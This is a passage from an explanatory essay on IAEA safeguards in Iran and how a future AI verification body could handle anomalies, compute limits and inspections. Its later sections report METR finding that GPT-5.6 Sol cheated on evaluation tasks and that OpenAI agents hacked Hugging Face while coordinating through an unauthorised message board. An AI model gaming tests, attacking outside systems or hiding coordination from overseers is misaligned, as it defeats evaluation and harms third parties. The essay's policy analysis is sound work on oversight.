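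Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a large amount of the uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). In February, the IAEA had told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and had asked to check the uranium inside. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

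Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found the country in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. According to the IAEA's November report, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

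At Fordow, inspectors could compare what they found with drawings, old samples and counts of machines, but they have no earlier observations of the Isfahan plant. Iran had also stopped applying the early-notice rule it accepted in 2003, so the IAEA did not get design information it could have used. The IAEA cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran could have installed at Isfahan, because it does not know how many Iran made.

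Diplomats think the enrichment plant is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and status were still unknown. If the diplomats are right, the tunnels could hold both near-weapons-grade uranium and a place to enrich it further. That possibility is a reason to inspect the plant urgently, but it isn't evidence that the plant is running. By November 2026, the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

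### What "not able to conclude" means

In the same report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA stated that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. This describes only what the IAEA knows, and it would have to write the same sentence whether every cylinder lay untouched under the rubble or Iran had moved them to a secret plant. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act on the IAEA's inability to verify, but that inability is still not a finding of diversion.

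The IAEA's earlier conclusions also go out of date. In February 2026 it could confirm that nobody had been reprocessing at two facilities in Tehran as of late December, but by June it could no longer say whether anyone was. In February it could not verify the size of the stockpile at the damaged plants, and by June it could not verify the size of Iran's stockpile at all. Several more months without access were enough to weaken its conclusions, even without new signs of wrongdoing.

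Iran's refusal to show its uranium is some evidence of diversion, since a government that still had all its uranium could answer many of the accusations by showing it. But a government that expects more air raids also has an innocent reason to hide where its uranium is, so the refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime.

### Do the rules apply in wartime?

Iran argues that the safeguards rules assume normal conditions, and that attacks and threats have made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in early November Iran said it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. On 19 November its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran had a right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used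 it. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that Iran would judge each request for access separately.

The IAEA replies that the agreement is still in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. In February Grossi wrote that Iran's duty to cooperate under Article 3 could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". The IAEA also relies on Article 68, which requires Iran to send a special report on possible losses. That duty covers a bombed store even without an explicit reference to war.

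The IAEA has the better legal argument, but the danger Iran describes is real. A list of the uranium's locations would help anyone planning another strike, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Grossi has promised his inspectors will try to protect confidential information. Iran has reason to doubt that they can, because the IAEA believes Iran obtained confidential agency documents.

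Danger to inspectors is a good reason to stop visits during an attack, as the IAEA did, but a weaker reason to refuse them months later. In spring 2026 an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet inspectors worked at Bushehr in early June. Iran meanwhile kept them out of the undamaged research reactor and JHL laboratory in Tehran. It also did not take up an offer to discuss the Isfahan plant's design at its atomic energy headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site.

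At the November Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason currently prevented access to the damaged plants (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran blames the attacks, and Najafi said that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Both sides are partly right. The attacks broke the IAEA's continuity of knowledge about the uranium, and Iran's refusal to report or give access has kept the agency from restoring it.

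Iran, Russia and China told the Board that full inspections could resume only after the fighting and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against another attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. On those terms, the IAEA might have to wait for a peace settlement before checking Iran's uranium, even though the settlement would have to cover that uranium.

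Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in stages, and told the Security Council in October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help. The undamaged sites in Tehran would be a sensible start, because inspectors already know them and visits there would not reveal where Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60%. Iran would still have to disclose that location, at least in confidence, before the IAEA could account for the stockpile.

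## Why do cases take years when the detection goals are weeks or months?

The IAEA aims to check high-enriched uranium every month, but by its report of November 2026, it had gone 17 months without checking Iran's. War explains part of that gap, but the IAEA had already spent about six years asking Iran about much smaller amounts of uranium, while its inspectors were regularly working in the country. The monthly goal determines how often inspectors look for signs of diversion, but doesn't limit how long they may take to find out what a sign means.

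### Where the detection goals come from

The goals are based on *conversion time*, which the IAEA defines as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The estimates assume that the state already has the plants it needs, has tested its processes, perhaps with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. They don't include the time needed to move the material to the workshop or assemble the weapon.

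| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Irradiated fuel containing either | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals in the last column come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which says detection time should "correspond approximately" to conversion time. The match is poor for metal. If a state removed high-enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection, it could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. The IAEA may also use longer intervals in states that have the broader conclusion.

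Under the 2001 glossary, the IAEA must also resolve every anomaly of one significant quantity or more "in a timely manner" to fully meet its inspection goal at a plant. The glossary doesn't give a number of days, and most of the material in the disputed cases weighed far less than a significant quantity.

The IAEA can therefore meet its goals while a serious question remains unresolved. According to FDD (2017), the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals in 2000 at 85% of the facilities that held plutonium, high-enriched uranium or similar material. That year, it was still waiting for South Korea to admit to a plutonium experiment that inspectors had first detected in 1997.

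For Iran's declared stockpile, though, the IAEA has missed the detection goal itself. In a June 2026 resolution, the Board noted that verification of the uranium was "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% was uranium hexafluoride, a pure compound, so the estimated conversion time is one to three weeks. That estimate assumes working plants. Bombs may have destroyed the ones Iran would need, but the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has others.

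### How long the cases took

| Case | First signal | First question | Access | Board finding | Referral | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | Second half of 1992 | Brief visit in September 1992, then refused | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 9 months |
| South Korea | November 1997 | December 1999 | Laser laboratory in March 2004 | None; criticised 26 November 2004 | None | 7 years |
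| Syria | April 2008 | By June 2008 | One visit in June 2008 | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | 3 years |
| Iran, 2002–2006 | August 2002 | September 2002 | February 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 3½ years |
| Iran, possible military dimensions | 2005 | 2005 | Suspected test building in September 2015 | None; closed 15 December 2015 | None | 10 years |
| Iran, four locations | 2018 | 2019 | February 2019 to August 2020 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | Nearly 8 years |

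The durations in the table start when the IAEA received a signal. Other governments sometimes knew sooner, as in Syria, so some of these cases arguably began earlier.

North Korea's case moved fastest because its government refused an inspection outright, and Libya's took about three months because its government admitted everything. In the slow cases, states kept talking and gave partial answers, so the IAEA usually had a reason to wait for the next answer.

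### Where the time went

Laboratories account for little of the delay. Even with the recent queues, results take a few months at most, so several rounds of sampling could fit into a year. In South Korea's case, the IAEA took longer to decide what to do with a result than to obtain it. It waited 25 months before raising the particles it had found in 1997 with the country. Some caution was reasonable, but the IAEA could have asked South Korea about the particles without accusing it of anything.

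Waiting for states to answer takes much longer. South Korea took more than four years to admit its plutonium experiment. Iran still had not accounted for the containers from Turquzabad eighteen months after promising to do so.

The IAEA's account of a dispute over Iran's new reactors shows how an exchange of letters can take a year. In February 2024 Iran told the agency that it had suspended the rule requiring early notice of new plants. The agency replied that Iran's safeguards agreement allows such changes only if both sides agree. Iran repeated its position on 12 June, and the agency repeated its request on 18 July. By February 2025, Iran had still not supplied design information for the reactors it had announced.

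Refused access delayed inspectors by 15 months at South Korea's laser laboratory and by more than three and a half years at Parchin. In Syria, inspectors did not return to Dair Alzour for 18 years. Refusing access slows fact-finding, but it can also lead to a faster non-compliance finding, as it did in North Korea.

The Board also added long delays. In Iran's first case, about 27 of the 42 months came after the Director General had reported breaches. In the case of the four locations, the Board called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent" in November 2022, and repeated this in June and November 2024. It found Iran in non-compliance 31 months after first using those words, compared with 35 days in North Korea's case.

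A shortage of votes does not fully explain the delay. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reports that 20 governments supported the June 2024 resolution, one more than voted for the finding a year later. A majority for a finding may have existed earlier, though voting to criticise a state is a smaller step for a government than voting to report it.

Governments often hold back in the Board to protect negotiations elsewhere, as the Europeans did with Iran in 2004. *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (Reuters in Dawn, June 2026) warned that even a resolution ordering Iran to declare its uranium could complicate American talks with Tehran.

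But diplomacy outside the IAEA can also end a case quickly, as it did in 2015, when Iran wanted sanctions relief. Faster laboratories and more inspectors would have shortened these cases only slightly, because the governments under investigation and those on the Board caused the largest delays.

### Deadlines

Bennett Ramberg, a former official at the US State Department, proposed a strict timetable for the Security Council. It would start once the IAEA had found a material breach and the state had failed to correct it within a set time. Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, quotes the steps:

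- Week 1: the Council demands that the state reverse course within two weeks.
- Week 3: all international trade with the state stops.
- Week 5: commercial flights stop.
- Week 7: a naval and air blockade begins.
- Week 9: military action begins.

Ford, who attended Board meetings on Iran for the American government from 2003, shared Ramberg's frustration. He complained that while the Board hesitated, Iran turned Natanz "from a hole in the ground into an operational enrichment plant". His complaint is only partly fair, because Iran had suspended enrichment for much of that time.

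Ford's main objection to the timetable is that a state could halt it with a superficial correction. Iran had often let inspectors into secret sites once they were discovered, sometimes after cleaning them. If granting such access counted as a correction, a state could hide a plant at little risk, since the worst outcome would be having to declare it.

A short deadline could also penalize states for honest errors. After a plutonium shortfall at Japan's Tokai fuel plant became public, the operator needed about two years to recover most of the missing material from the equipment. Under a deadline of a few weeks, Japan would have looked as if it were refusing to account for the plutonium.

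Pressing a state too quickly can also make it less cooperative. Fifteen days after the Board demanded access, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Iran has previously reacted to the Board's rebukes by expanding its nuclear work or restricting inspectors, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. Iran's decision to end the Cairo agreement in November 2025 fits that pattern. The IAEA suggests in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that "incremental steps" could lead back to normal inspections.

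This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Board's patience before the 2026 referral did not improve Iran's cooperation either. Pressure also sometimes works. Within ten weeks of the Board's June 2020 call for access, Iran agreed to open Varamin and Marivan, although this was a limited request that Iran could grant without admitting anything.

A deadline for reporting open questions to the Board would be safer than a deadline for deciding whether a state is guilty. For example, if a serious question stayed open for six months, the Director General could have to tell the Board what the state had answered and what the IAEA still needed, but the Board would not have to decide anything. Under such a rule, the Board would have heard about South Korea's plutonium by mid-2000 instead of 2004. Like the Road-map's deadlines, the rule could not make anyone tell the truth. It would also embarrass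 some governments over innocent mistakes, so it should exclude minor accounting errors.

### Automatic powers after a finding

Pierre Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to agree on its response before the next case arose. In January 2006, weeks before the Board reported Iran, he called for a binding resolution that would automatically authorise three steps against any state the IAEA found in non-compliance (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Goldschmidt (2008) developed the idea and included a model "Temporary Complementary Protocol" to widen the IAEA's powers in such cases.

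According to Ford's summary, the resolution would immediately give inspectors more authority than they have under a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The state would also have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing for a renewable period and accept an older type of safeguards agreement that stays in force if the state leaves the NPT. That agreement would prevent it from escaping inspection as North Korea did.

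The plan is attractive because one veto could no longer block the response. The Security Council met to discuss Iran on 27 October 2026, seven weeks after the referral. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (AFP, in Al-Monitor, 2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

Ford's main objection is that the real decision would move from the Council to the Board, which he thought was already too political. Any permanent member can now block a measure in the Council, but under an automatic rule they would all have to agree to stop one. Russia and China would have little reason to accept this change. Ford still supported a modest version limited to the IAEA's own work, such as extra inspection rights and the longer-lasting agreement.

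Automatic consequences could also make findings rarer. The Board avoided a non-compliance finding in South Korea's case, even though the only automatic consequence would have been a report to the Security Council. If a finding also shut down a country's enrichment plants, its allies would fight harder to prevent it. The modest version reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Even if the Council adopted the plan, it would save less time than its supporters might hope. The new powers would start only after a finding, which in the case of the four locations came more than six years after the first question. Automatic powers would save the time governments spend negotiating a mandate, but a state could still refuse to obey it, as Iran did when it refused the IAEA access to Parchin despite the Council's 2010 order.

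### More frequent special inspections

The IAEA can already request special inspections before any finding. If it did so regularly, including for minor questions, a request would look less like an accusation. A request would also force an early answer, as it did in North Korea. The IAEA never made a formal request at Parchin and did not force an early answer there.

The main risk of demanding a special inspection is that the state refuses and the Board does nothing. Other governments would then learn that they can refuse one without consequences, which would weaken the IAEA's strongest legal tool. This might well have happened at Parchin, because Iran was already under sanctions. A government with a genuine military secret might also refuse a formal demand when it would have accepted a quiet visit.

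The IAEA could reduce both risks by first using special inspections for ordinary cases in states that have no Additional Protocol. Egypt's unexplained uranium particles would have been a good candidate, because Egypt was broadly cooperative and the question was specific. A few uneventful special inspections like this would make it easier to request one in a harder case.

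## How should an AI verification body move from a signal to a finding?

No international agreement yet lets inspectors check how countries develop AI. Researchers have drafted several that borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support that year for an AI body similar to the IAEA.

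An AI verification body would soon have to deal with ambiguous signals, as the IAEA does. Its founders would have to settle in advance how long it may ask questions, when its inspectors may enter a building, and who decides whether a country has broken the rules.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals focus on computing power, because the most advanced AI models need thousands of specialised chips. Developers train a model by using the chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform.

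The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

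*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, examines how to check compliance with whatever rules governments choose. It considers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Inspectors would check that a company's declared work is accurately described and within the rules. They would also look for undeclared data centres and for undeclared work in known ones.

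### What would count as an anomaly?

The IAEA's definition of an anomaly would also suit AI verification. It would cover any condition that might result from a breach, or that stops inspectors from drawing a conclusion.

| Signal | Closest nuclear evidence | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the register | A missing fuel assembly | An unrecorded repair or transfer |
| More power use than the declared work needs | Material unaccounted for | A faulty meter or inefficient software |
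| A gap in the logs | A failed camera or broken seal | A disk failure |
| A model that performs better than its declared training should allow | A particle enriched above the declared level | Better training data or a flawed test |
| An incident report from a developer | A special report of lost material | An accident, promptly disclosed |
| A whistleblower's report | Intelligence from another government | A misunderstanding or a grudge |

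Missing chips are the easiest of these to interpret, because inspectors can count chips and the total should match what the government declared. Under the MIRI draft, governments would update a register of their chip clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so a government could not explain a shortfall by saying it had thrown the chips away.

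The first inventory would be harder because many chips are already in private hands. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Measurements of power use always have some error, and they give little information about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a government is trying to fool the inspectors.

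Whistleblowers could be more useful in AI verification than they have been in nuclear cases. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. It's hard to keep that many people quiet, although a government could choose a small, vetted team, and AI may take over more of the engineering. Nuclear safeguards don't protect informants from their own government. The MIRI draft would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent whistleblowing and offer informants asylum.

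Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. After its experience with the forged letters about uranium from Niger, the IAEA would hardly base a finding on one unsupported document. An AI body should open an inquiry when a credible whistleblower comes forward, but it should likewise look for independent evidence before accusing anyone. It should also be more lenient with developers who promptly report their own accidents, as the IAEA's Board was with Libya, to encourage reporting.

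### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Uranium leaves traces for years. In 2020 inspectors found particles at Varamin, where the IAEA believes work had ended in 2003. But a chip keeps no lasting record of a calculation once it starts another, so inspectors who arrive late would depend on stored files, power records and what people tell them.

Weights are also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a copy abroad in under two minutes. Libya no longer had its centrifuges after it gave them up, but a developer who hands over a forbidden model may have kept a copy, and no inspection could prove otherwise.

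A breach can also happen much faster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach their 10²⁴ limit. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. The IAEA's one-month detection goal would be far too slow to catch a 28-hour breach, though it would suit the months-long projects Baker and colleagues have in mind.

Even a sensible compute threshold would go out of date, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 27 times as much three years earlier.

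The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to start with the countries most advanced in AI, the United States and China. Private companies own most of the data centres there, and a company that rents out chips may not know what its customers are doing with them.

These are good reasons to reject an "IAEA for AI" if that means copying the agency's measurements or its membership bargain. AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity or the swipe sample. But the procedural problem is much the same, because an inspector with an unexplained power reading, like one with an unexplained particle, has to question someone who may be lying. Verification is easier for AI in one respect. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so a verification body could count new chips as they leave the factory.

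### What the proposals say about inspections and findings

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the technology for verifying AI agreements still needs years of research. They propose giving inspectors more access in the meantime. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while engineers work on chips that can securely report their own location.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

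- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They warn that the security features in today's chips are probably not robust enough. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

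Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with steps of increasing severity. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that some chips be turned off. Governments could also impose partial penalties, to deter a country from hiding a large breach in a series of small, ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues set no deadlines for these steps and do not specify which institution should take them.

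The MIRI draft specifies both deadlines and institutions. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, compared with a maximum of ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer was inadequate, the accuser could ask an Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The Council would also decide whether a violation had occurred, and could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

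The weak point is how the Council decides. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The IAEA's Board has voted on five findings of non-compliance, one each against Iraq, North Korea and Syria and two against Iran, and each had at least one vote against it, so none would have passed by consensus.

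Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Their draft relies on the United States and China to watch each other with their own intelligence services, and gives both of them everything the technical staff learn. This might well expose a breach, but other countries would then have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one, with no finding to help them.

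Much of this research is about training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, leaves the detection of unauthorised deployment to future work. Two cases from 2026 show how hard it can be to establish what a finished model can do or has done.

### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest taking a person a whole day.

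On many of them, Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

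According to R&D World, the confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

Suppose an agreement required special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above, say, 40 hours. Sol would be well below the limit by METR's usual rule and above it by the other two, so the American government could cite 11 hours and a rival government 270, both from the same test. The IAEA's task was easier when it found uranium particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, because Iran offered an explanation for the enrichment level instead of disputing the measurement.

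An AI body should choose its scoring rule before it tests anything, and publish what the result would have been under the alternatives. If a reasonable alternative would put the model on the other side of the limit, the body should call the result inconclusive. Developers might then welcome models that cheat, because cheating would let them avoid a clear result. An inconclusive test should therefore lead to more testing, and the safeguards should stay in place until that testing is finished.

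OpenAI gave METR extensive access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. An international body could let a developer check a report for trade secrets and publish a reply, but it could not let the developer approve the conclusions.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out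 on 26 August.

The report appeared only about six weeks after the attack, whereas the IAEA took 25 months just to ask South Korea about the particles it had found in 1997. The investigators also stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. An AI body should copy this practice, because it lets readers know about important omissions without revealing the secrets.

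The investigation's main limitation was its scope, which the investigators had to agree with OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, they could examine only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data came from 7–13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has reported.

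Iran's 2007 work plan with the IAEA had a similar flaw, because Iran helped to decide which questions the agency could ask. Investigators need the right to follow evidence into earlier events and related systems. If they depend on an invitation, a company that fears a wide search can refuse to invite them. The agreement therefore has to give them the right to enter.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. If an agreement made the records compulsory, the verification body could learn how often each kind of incident has an innocent cause.

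### Two hundred data centres

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres. Each month, the AI verification body compares the computation each centre has declared with the amount estimated from its power meter readings. If the estimate exceeds the declared amount by more than three standard deviations, the body opens a case.

With normally distributed errors and no cheating, the chance of a false alarm in any one test is 0.135%. Over a year, that gives:

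200 × 12 × 0.00135 ≈ 3.2 false alarms

At two standard deviations, there would be about 55 false alarms a year. If half the data centres were American and half Chinese, each country would have about 27, more than the 20 challenge inspections the MIRI draft allows. A small staff could properly investigate three false alarms a year.

The stricter threshold also misses more breaches. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, and the body can measure a month's computation with a standard deviation of 2%. The threshold is then an excess of 6%. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 28 hours, or about 4% of the month, so it would set off the alarm only about 15% of the time. If one centre a year hid such a run, then over 20 years the body would have about 65 false alarms and detect about three of the 20 runs. To catch such a run 95% of the time, it would have to reduce the standard deviation to about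 0.8%.

An alarm is therefore weak evidence on its own. A second alarm at the same centre within twelve months would be much stronger evidence, because chance would produce such a pair among the 200 centres only about once in 20 years. Inspectors would first have to rule out a badly calibrated meter, which could cause both alarms.

Now suppose that one of these centres, owned by a company that rents out chips, shows an excess of 7%. The case could follow this timetable:

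| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company must preserve all its logs |
| 1–2 | The body checks its own meters and calculations |
| 2 | It sends questions to the government and the company |
| 7 | Answers are due |
| 8 | Inspectors enter |
| 21 | The technical staff report |
| 30 | Governments vote |

### Preserving the logs

The verification body has to start by ordering the company to preserve its logs, before the company knows what the inspectors suspect. Iran renovated the Kalaye workshop before inspectors could take samples, and rebuilt the suspected test site at Parchin while inspectors waited for access. A company can delete a log file much faster than Iran could renovate a workshop, and that file may be the only evidence.

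The agreement must also specify how long companies keep their records. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could protect privacy by storing data only briefly, perhaps for days. If tests were monthly, a company could then lawfully delete the relevant records before the alarm. Ninety days would be safer. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing the data.

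Privacy is a serious objection, because the logs may contain medical records or state secrets. The company could keep them encrypted on its own premises and send the body only a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Inspectors could then confirm months later that a log hadn't been changed. A hash can't show that the log was accurate when it was made, so inspectors would still need the power readings and interviews.

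### Questions, then access

The staff check their own equipment before they accuse anyone, as the IAEA does with an odd swipe sample. They then ask the company and its government for an explanation within the deadlines in the MIRI draft. The company answers that a faulty software update made its chips repeat some calculations, so they used more power without doing more useful work.

Inspectors can test this by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs, with and without the update, on computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues discuss such partial reruns as a check on declarations, but warn that a clever cheat might be able to fake the records the check relies on.

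Five days may be too short for an honest company with a complicated fault, as the long clean-up at Japan's Tokai fuel plant suggests. If a company misses the deadline, the verification body should therefore visit it without presuming guilt.

The visit should go ahead unless a large majority of governments votes to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA spent months making informal requests to North Korea before it demanded a special inspection, and by then a refusal had become a crisis. If every serious alarm led to a visit, including about three false alarms a year, requests for access would be routine.

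While inspectors are on their way, the MIRI draft would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. This might catch someone removing chips, but model weights can be sent over a network, so the body would also need to monitor outgoing traffic and block large transfers that the company cannot explain. Iran removed experienced inspectors in 2023 while important questions were still open, so governments should approve a list of inspectors in advance and have no right to change it during a case.

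The main argument against automatic access is that an inspector who can examine a company's models might steal technology worth billions of dollars. The risk is greater than at most nuclear plants, since a thief could carry a model away on a small drive. Inspectors could start with automated tests on secured computers that reveal only whether the work complied with the rules. If the tests did not settle the question, the company could show inspectors more or propose another way to answer it. As with managed access under the Additional Protocol, the restrictions would still have to let inspectors answer the question that brought them there.

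### A technical assessment and a separate vote

Suppose the inspectors find that the faulty update accounts for three of the seven percentage points. The remaining four are within measurement error, but a 28-hour prohibited run would also use about that much. The logs for one weekend are missing, and the company blames a failed disk.

The staff should report separately what they measured, how likely each explanation is, and whether they could verify compliance. In this case, they might judge a prohibited run unlikely (10 to 30%) and add that they can't rule it out because of the missing logs. Vague wording such as "no longer outstanding" caused trouble in Iran's case.

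Governments would learn more from a probability range with written reasons than from the phrase "not inconsistent", although probabilities can look more precise than they are and governments would argue over whether 30% should have been 40%. A second team inside the verification body should challenge the estimate before the body releases it, as the IAEA's red teams have occasionally done.

Governments would then vote. The IAEA keeps this decision separate from the technical work, and an AI body should do the same, because inspectors who also imposed penalties would face more pressure to alter their conclusions. The separation is never complete, as when ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance" in 2003. The staff should therefore send their assessment to every member at the same time, without first seeking political approval.

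The governments should be able to vote for one of three outcomes: a finding of breach, a finding that compliance can't be verified, or closure. The second resembles paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement, and it fits this case. The vote would need a deadline, because the IAEA's Board left serious questions about Iran without a finding for years. The accused country should be able to speak but not vote.

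The most serious objection to this procedure is that the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and an agreement without them would be of little use. One compromise would be to keep the MIRI draft's consensus rule for penalties but drop it for inspections and technical reports. A powerful country could then block sanctions against itself, but it could not keep inspectors out or stop other governments from reading what they found. The IAEA already works under a similar limit, since permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions.

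### Limits while the case is open

Iran installed centrifuges while the IAEA waited for answers, so delay could work in Iran's favour. The problem is worse with AI, because a company could finish a prohibited model before its first answer was due. The verification body therefore needs some power to limit what a data centre does during an investigation.

The MIRI draft would require chips to be turned off whenever inspectors cannot verify their use. That is too harsh a response to a first alarm that is probably false. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, turning off 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $14 million. A government could also try to slow a rival down by provoking alarms in its data centres.

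Scher and Thiergart describe a milder measure, in which inspectors would restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips need to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so the centre could keep serving its customers but could no longer train a large model efficiently. The body should order a full shutdown only if the company refused access or destroyed its logs.

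The head of the technical staff should be able to impose these limits immediately, but they should expire after 30 days unless governments renew them. Scher and colleagues use the same period for emergency changes to the thresholds in their draft. A fixed end date would protect an innocent company from a prolonged investigation, but it would also give a guilty company a reason to stall until the limits expire. So the 30 days should start again if a company misses its deadlines or withholds records.

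In the imagined case, the governments vote that compliance could not be verified. The company may well be innocent, so a partial penalty of the kind Baker and colleagues suggest would be unfair. Inspectors could instead install a second set of sensors and test the centre every week for six months. If they found nothing more, the body would close the case and record that four percentage points and one weekend remained unexplained.
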